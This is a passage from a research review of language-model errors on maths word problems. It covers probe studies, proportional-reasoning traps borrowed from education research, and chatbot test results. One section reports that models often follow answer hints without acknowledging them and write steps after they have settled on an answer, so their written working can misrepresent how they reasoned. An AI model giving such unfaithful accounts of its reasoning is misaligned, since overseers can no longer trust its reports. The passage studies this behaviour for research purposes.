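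Error counts are also hard to compare between papers because each paper sorts errors differently. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) uses seven labels, made by grouping models' own comments on their wrong answers. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) uses more than twenty, and at least three of them would count as misreadings in the pen example. For the same set of replies, misreadings could therefore be the largest class under one scheme and several small classes under another.

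Many newer studies use a language model to sort the errors, and the model makes errors of its own. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a student's solution. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred. They showed no such bias for slips in calculation or unit conversion. An automatic count could therefore attribute a misreading of the question to a later step.

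### Whether the working is a fair record

All of these counts assume that the written steps show how the model reached its answer, which isn't always true. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed a hint about the answer in the prompt without mentioning it in their working. Models can also go on writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) estimates that 217 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT treated it as a way to interpret the model. It also warns that the working is especially likely to mislead when the model already leans towards an answer.

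A model's written steps tend to be a more faithful account of how it reached its answer when it needs them to get the answer right. The 2022 models could rarely solve GSM8K problems without steps, so their steps are better evidence of how they reached their answers than those of a model like Qwen4-Max, which could usually solve the problems without them.

#### Calculating while writing

Researchers can check some of this with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular value, such as the result of a sum, from the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) discusses an experiment on short arithmetic problems in which the final answer depends on a sub-answer. Before the model wrote any steps, a probe could read the sub-answer 51% of the time and the final answer 18% of the time. Once the model was writing its steps, the figures were 95% to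 100%. This suggests that the model did its calculations while writing, so the steps were part of how it reached the answer.

When the model had to answer without writing out steps, a probe could read the intermediate answer about 70% of the time just before the model gave its final answer. A reader would not see an error in that intermediate answer.

#### Planning before writing

A model may choose which steps to take before it writes any of them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on computer-generated school problems, such as finding the number of backpacks in a school from a list of relations between classrooms and bags. The problems contained many quantities that weren't needed, but the model almost never calculated them and reached 99% accuracy. Probes showed that it had identified the quantities it needed before it wrote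 the first step.

Ye and colleagues could sometimes predict a mistake from their model's internal state before it began its solution. If larger models work in a similar way, a missing step in the written solution is the result of a bad plan that the reader can't see. They found that GPT-4 made similar mistakes, but they couldn't examine its internal state. Their own model may be unusual, because its training solutions never included an unnecessary step.

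#### Slips with the right answer inside

A model can write a wrong answer even when its internal activations contain information about the correct one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 800 three-digit additions. It applied probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations, at the equals sign, just before the answer. One probe predicted the first digit the model would write about 92% of the time. Another predicted the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, although the model got half of the sums wrong.

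The probe might simply have learned to add the two numbers itself, so Sun and colleagues trained other probes to read those numbers. These succeeded at an early layer, but the correct sum became readable only in later layers, so the original probe was probably reading something the model had calculated. The researchers cautiously suggest that the network holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and sometimes fails to turn it into the right digit.

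Probes also predicted whether the model was about to make a mistake. They were right over 90% of the time on plain sums, where guessing would be right half the time, and 80% to 90% of the time on the written steps of word problems that needed only addition. When the model redid the steps that a probe flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

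## Ratio and proportion problems

Solving some word problems requires recognizing whether two quantities are related by multiplication or addition. A model that chooses the wrong relationship can do every later calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer. Researchers in mathematics education have long studied this mistake in pupils, and some of the questions they wrote now serve as tests for chatbots.

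Two quantities are proportional if one is always the same multiple of the other. Van Dooren, Vamvakoussi and Verschaffel (2018) write this as f(x) = ax in *Proportional reasoning*, a guide for teachers. In the biscuit problem, where 3 cups of flour make 12 biscuits, x is the number of biscuits and a is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 cup per biscuit, so 20 biscuits need 5 cups. Doubling the biscuits doubles the flour, and zero biscuits need no flour. A relation that fails either check isn't proportional.

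### Adding instead of multiplying

A pupil might notice that 20 biscuits is 8 more than 12, add 8 to the 3 cups and answer 11. According to the guide, this is among the errors that research on proportional reasoning reports most often. In the guide's example, 6 kg of strawberries need 3 kg of sugar, and pupils must work out how much sugar 18 kg need. The answer is 9 kg, but pupils who add the extra 12 kg to the 3 kg get 15 kg. Degrande, Verschaffel and Van Dooren (2020) describe the same mistake with a car that covers 8 miles in 2 minutes. Asked how far it goes in 6 minutes, pupils add the 4 extra minutes to the 8 miles and answer 12 miles instead of 24.

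Addition can give the right answer to a ratio problem. A pupil who reasons that each cup of flour makes 4 biscuits and counts 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 is correct, because each step adds flour and biscuits in the right ratio. The mistake is to add the same number to both quantities. Younger children make it most often, but it persists after teaching, particularly when the numbers don't divide evenly. It is less common with familiar rates, such as a price per item.

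### Multiplying instead of adding

The opposite mistake is to treat a relation as proportional when it isn't. Van Dooren, De Bock and colleagues (2004), in *Students' Overreliance on Proportionality*, tested 729 Flemish primary pupils on proportional and non-proportional problems. In one non-proportional problem, two girls run laps of a track at the same speed, but Kim started before Ellen. When Ellen has run 5 laps, Kim has run 15. Pupils must work out how many laps Kim has run when Ellen has run 30. Kim stays 10 laps ahead, so the answer is 40. A pupil who assumes that Kim has always run three times as many laps as Ellen answers 90.

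| School year | Proportional problems solved correctly (%) | Pupils who treated the runners problem as proportional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 53.9 | 4.6 |
| Grade 4 | 73.7 | 17.0 |
| Grade 5 | 90.3 | 35.8 |
| Grade 6 | 94.9 | 50.3 |

The mistake became more common as pupils got better at problems that really are proportional. The same paper cites an American study in which 32 of 33 trainee primary teachers also gave the proportional answer to a similar question.

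The numbers in a problem can influence whether a pupil adds or multiplies. De Bock, Van Dooren and Verschaffel (2009), in *From addition to multiplication and back*, gave 325 pupils additive and proportional problems, half with numbers in whole-number ratios and half without. Younger pupils tended to add on every problem, and older ones to multiply. Many in between used both methods and chose between them based on the numbers. The 2018 guide reports that pupils do better on the runners problem when the ratios aren't whole numbers, for example with 4 and 6 laps instead of 4 and 8.

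### Chatbots on questions that pupils get wrong

Memiş (2025), in *Examining the potential and pitfalls of AI in problem solving*, asked ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Copilot 14 ratio and proportion questions in September 2024. Each tool saw each question once, in a new conversation and with no further guidance. A reply counted as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. ChatGPT-4 got 10 right, Gemini 8 and Copilot 7.

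All three solved the questions that needed only a standard procedure, such as finding x in x : 4 = 20 : 35. They also identified the sweetest of three cups of sugar water, which wasn't the one with the most sugar. At least five of the other questions describe relations that look proportional but aren't.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer if treated as proportional | Tools that got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
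| Sue and Jack run equally fast, and Jack started first. Jack has run 4 laps when Sue has run 2. How many has he run when she has run 6? | 8 | 12 | None |
| Bert turns 2 and Lies turns 6 today. How old is Lies when Bert is 12? | 16 | 36 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Five people play a piece of music in 10 minutes. How long do ten people take? | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | ChatGPT-4, Gemini |
| A 12 m locomotive with 4 carriages makes a 52 m train. How long is it with 8 carriages? | 92 m | 104 m | All three |
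| A ladder with 2 steps takes 8 matchsticks (shown in a picture). How many does one with 6 steps take? | 20 | 24 | None |

In the first question, Sue runs 4 more laps to go from 2 to 6. Jack runs at the same speed, so he also runs 4 more and reaches 8. All three tools answered 12 by treating his lead as a ratio, as if he ran twice as fast, which contradicts the question's first sentence. Pupils make the same mistake, and whole-number ratios like the ones in this question encourage it.

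The tools didn't always get the same questions wrong as pupils. All three answered the train question correctly, although about a third of the Flemish pupils who answered it gave the proportional answer. Gemini's error on the age question seems to have been an arithmetic slip rather than a misreading of the question. Memiş describes one reply in which Gemini reasoned correctly but calculated 12 + 4, the sum that the age question needs, as 22.

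The three tools gave 17 wrong replies between them.

| Type of error | Wrong replies | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reading of the data, particularly in questions with pictures | 9 | 53 |
| Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | 7 | 41 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 6 |

The largest group is therefore weak evidence about proportional reasoning. One question asked for the ratio of two coloured areas in a drawing. ChatGPT-4 found the red area correctly but missed that the yellow region was two units high, so its error came before any reasoning about ratios. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of models on visual mathematics questions, audited 83 items and likewise found that non-reasoning models failed mainly because they misread the picture. Without the ladder and coloured-area questions, which all three tools got wrong, the scores in Memiş's test would be 10, 8 and 7 out of 12.

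The ranking of the tools is also uncertain. ChatGPT-4 and Copilot differed on only three questions, all in ChatGPT-4's favour. If the tools were equally good, three differences would all favour the same tool a quarter of the time. The test recorded only one reply per question, so it can't show how consistent the errors were.

### Old methods on reworded problems

Asking for step-by-step working doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of error. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) changed the mathematics of well-known puzzles while keeping most of the wording. They ended every prompt with "Please think step by step."

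One set of puzzles concerned people working together, where the output depends on the number of workers. The altered versions had people walking together, where the distance doesn't depend on how many walk. In an invented example, if 5 workers make 5 tables in 5 hours, 100 workers make 100 tables in 5 hours. But if 5 friends walking together cover 5 miles in 5 hours, 100 friends need 100 hours to cover 100 miles. A model that applies the table method to the walk would wrongly answer 5 hours.

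GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original puzzles to 33.3% on the altered ones, and Gemini 1.5's fell from 94.7% to 19.3%. Only ChatGPT 3.5, which started much lower, had a drop small enough to be due to chance. Across all five models, 52.8% of the wrong replies to the altered puzzles still used the number of people in the calculation. The human volunteers found the altered puzzles easier than the originals, though there were only five volunteers and each answered a fifth of the questions.

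Another set made the reverse change. The originals describe something that doubles every day, so if a virus infects a whole city in 6 days, half the city has it after 5. In the altered versions, the number grows by the same amount each day. If it starts from zero, the number is proportional to time, so half the city has the virus after 3 days. Average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5%, and about half of the wrong replies repeated the original solution in full. The models missed a simple linear relation because the wording suggested a more complicated one.

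OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged only 10.0% over three altered sets, although changing just the numbers hardly affected its score. These results suggest that the models matched the problems to familiar puzzles and used the methods for those puzzles. But the original puzzles are famous and probably appear many times in training data, so the drops likely overstate how often a model would pick the wrong relation in an ordinary homework question.

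#### Newer models

Models from 2025 do much better on ordinary problems but still get some trick problems wrong. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. The prompt said only that the model was solving a mathematical word problem. The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 standard problems on every try. These included 20 questions from PISA, the international school survey, which 15-year-olds had solved 41% of the time on average.

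The study also used 39 classic problems that require pupils to think about the real situation. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 51.3% of the time, o3 79.5% and GPT-5 80.0%. One problem gives the number of Christmas cards a shop sells in December and asks how many it will sell in the next three months. In the version that the 2004 Flemish paper quotes, the number is 312, so a proportional answer would be 3 × 312 = 936. o3 replied that sales would be close to zero because people stop buying the cards after Christmas.

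Strohmaier and colleagues didn't score the proportional traps separately, so the 80% doesn't measure proportional reasoning. They expected prompts or training aimed at checking a problem against reality to raise that figure, but they didn't test this.

### What written steps expose

Written working shows which relation a model used, even when the working is wrong. The table shows PaLM 62B's faulty working on the wire and grocery bill problems from the previous section, along with its working on a third problem from the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper.

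| Problem | Working by PaLM 62B | Correct working |
|---|---|---|
| A 4-foot wire is cut into 6-inch pieces. How many pieces? | 4 × 6 = 24 | 4 × 12 = 48 inches, 48 ÷ 6 = 8 |
| A ship sails for 3 hours at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6. How long does the return take? | 3 × 6 = 18 | 3 × 10 = 30 miles, 30 ÷ 6 = 5 hours |
| A $40 grocery bill has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery fee and a $4 tip added. What is the total? | 40 × 1.25 = 50, 50 + 3 = 53 | 40 + 10 + 3 + 4 = 57 |

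In the wire problem, the model didn't convert feet to inches, and it multiplied where it should have divided. Correcting only one of these errors would still have given a wrong answer, because 48 × 6 is 288 and 4 ÷ 6 is less than one piece.

In the ship problem, the distance is fixed, so time and speed are inversely proportional. The model multiplied the outward time by the return speed, which does not give the distance of either trip, and answered "18 miles" when the question was about hours. The units in the written steps make the error easy to spot.

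In the delivery problem, a reader who saw only the answer 53 would probably suspect an error in the percentage, since that is the hardest part. The steps show that the model handled the 25% correctly but left out the tip, so practice with percentages would not address the error.

Wei and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors that a larger model fixed, so they don't show how common such errors were.

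### Results by school topic

Most papers report one score for a whole test set, which hides how well a model does on ratios. *MathFish* (Lucy, August and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to connect problems with school topics. It matches 9,900 problems from teaching materials to a set of 385 American curriculum standards, which are short descriptions of what pupils should learn.

The main figures measure whether a model can recognise which standard a problem teaches, not whether it can solve the problem. In one task, the model saw a problem and a standard and had to say whether they matched. When the standard's wording mentioned proportion, the rate of false matches was 26% for GPT-4, 27% for Mixtral and 35% for Llama 2.

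That looks like the pupils' habit of treating problems as proportional when they are not, but the resemblance may be superficial. A model could label a problem wrongly and still solve it by the right method.

Lucy and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the GSM8K test questions. It placed 21.8% of them under ratios and proportional relationships, so the set contains many more ratio problems than MultiArith. The figure is approximate because GPT-4 found the exact set of standards for only 4.8% of problems whose correct labels were known, though about 80% of the standards it chose were in the right broad topic.

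They also measured several models' accuracy on the GSM8K questions, but they broke down the results by school year rather than topic. Accuracy was lower on questions matched to standards for later school years, and it fell at similar rates for small and large models. American schools teach ratios mainly in grades 6 and 7, towards the upper end of GSM8K's range, so ratio problems may have been harder than average for these models. The breakdown can't confirm that, because schools teach other topics in the same years.

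### Prompt formats on ratio problems

No published study appears to compare zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting specifically on ratio, rate or percentage problems. Memiş used only the bare question, and Ma and colleagues always asked for steps. No 2026 study appears to have retested Memiş's questions. The strongest current models would very probably solve the runners problem, since they solve far harder ones, but that is a guess.

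Researchers who have already run several prompt formats on GSM8K could easily fill part of this gap by comparing their results on the questions labelled as ratio problems, of which there should be between 250 and 300. At 90% accuracy, a score on that many questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect the large gains from written steps in small models but not the small effects of worked examples.

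#### Could a worked example invite the wrong method?

A worked example of a proportional problem could plausibly make a model more likely to multiply when it should add, though this is an inference that no experiment described here tested. If the prompt contained the paint exemplar, a model that imitated its method on the runners problem would write that Jack runs 4 ÷ 2 = 2 laps for each of Sue's and has therefore run 6 × 2 = 12 laps.

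This is plausible because pupils gave more proportional answers to the runners problem in the years when schools were teaching them proportion, and reasoning models sometimes copy steps from an example that resembles the question. But all three of Memiş's tools made the mistake with no example in the prompt, and worked examples have made little difference to the accuracy of most recent models on ordinary word problems. The effect, if it exists, might be confined to weaker models.

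An experiment could settle this by testing a model on the same additive problems with four prompts: no example, a proportional example, an additive example, and one of each. The 2018 guide recommends that teachers set proportional and non-proportional problems side by side, with varied numbers, so that pupils learn to ask which relation applies. The prompt with both examples would be the closest equivalent for a model.
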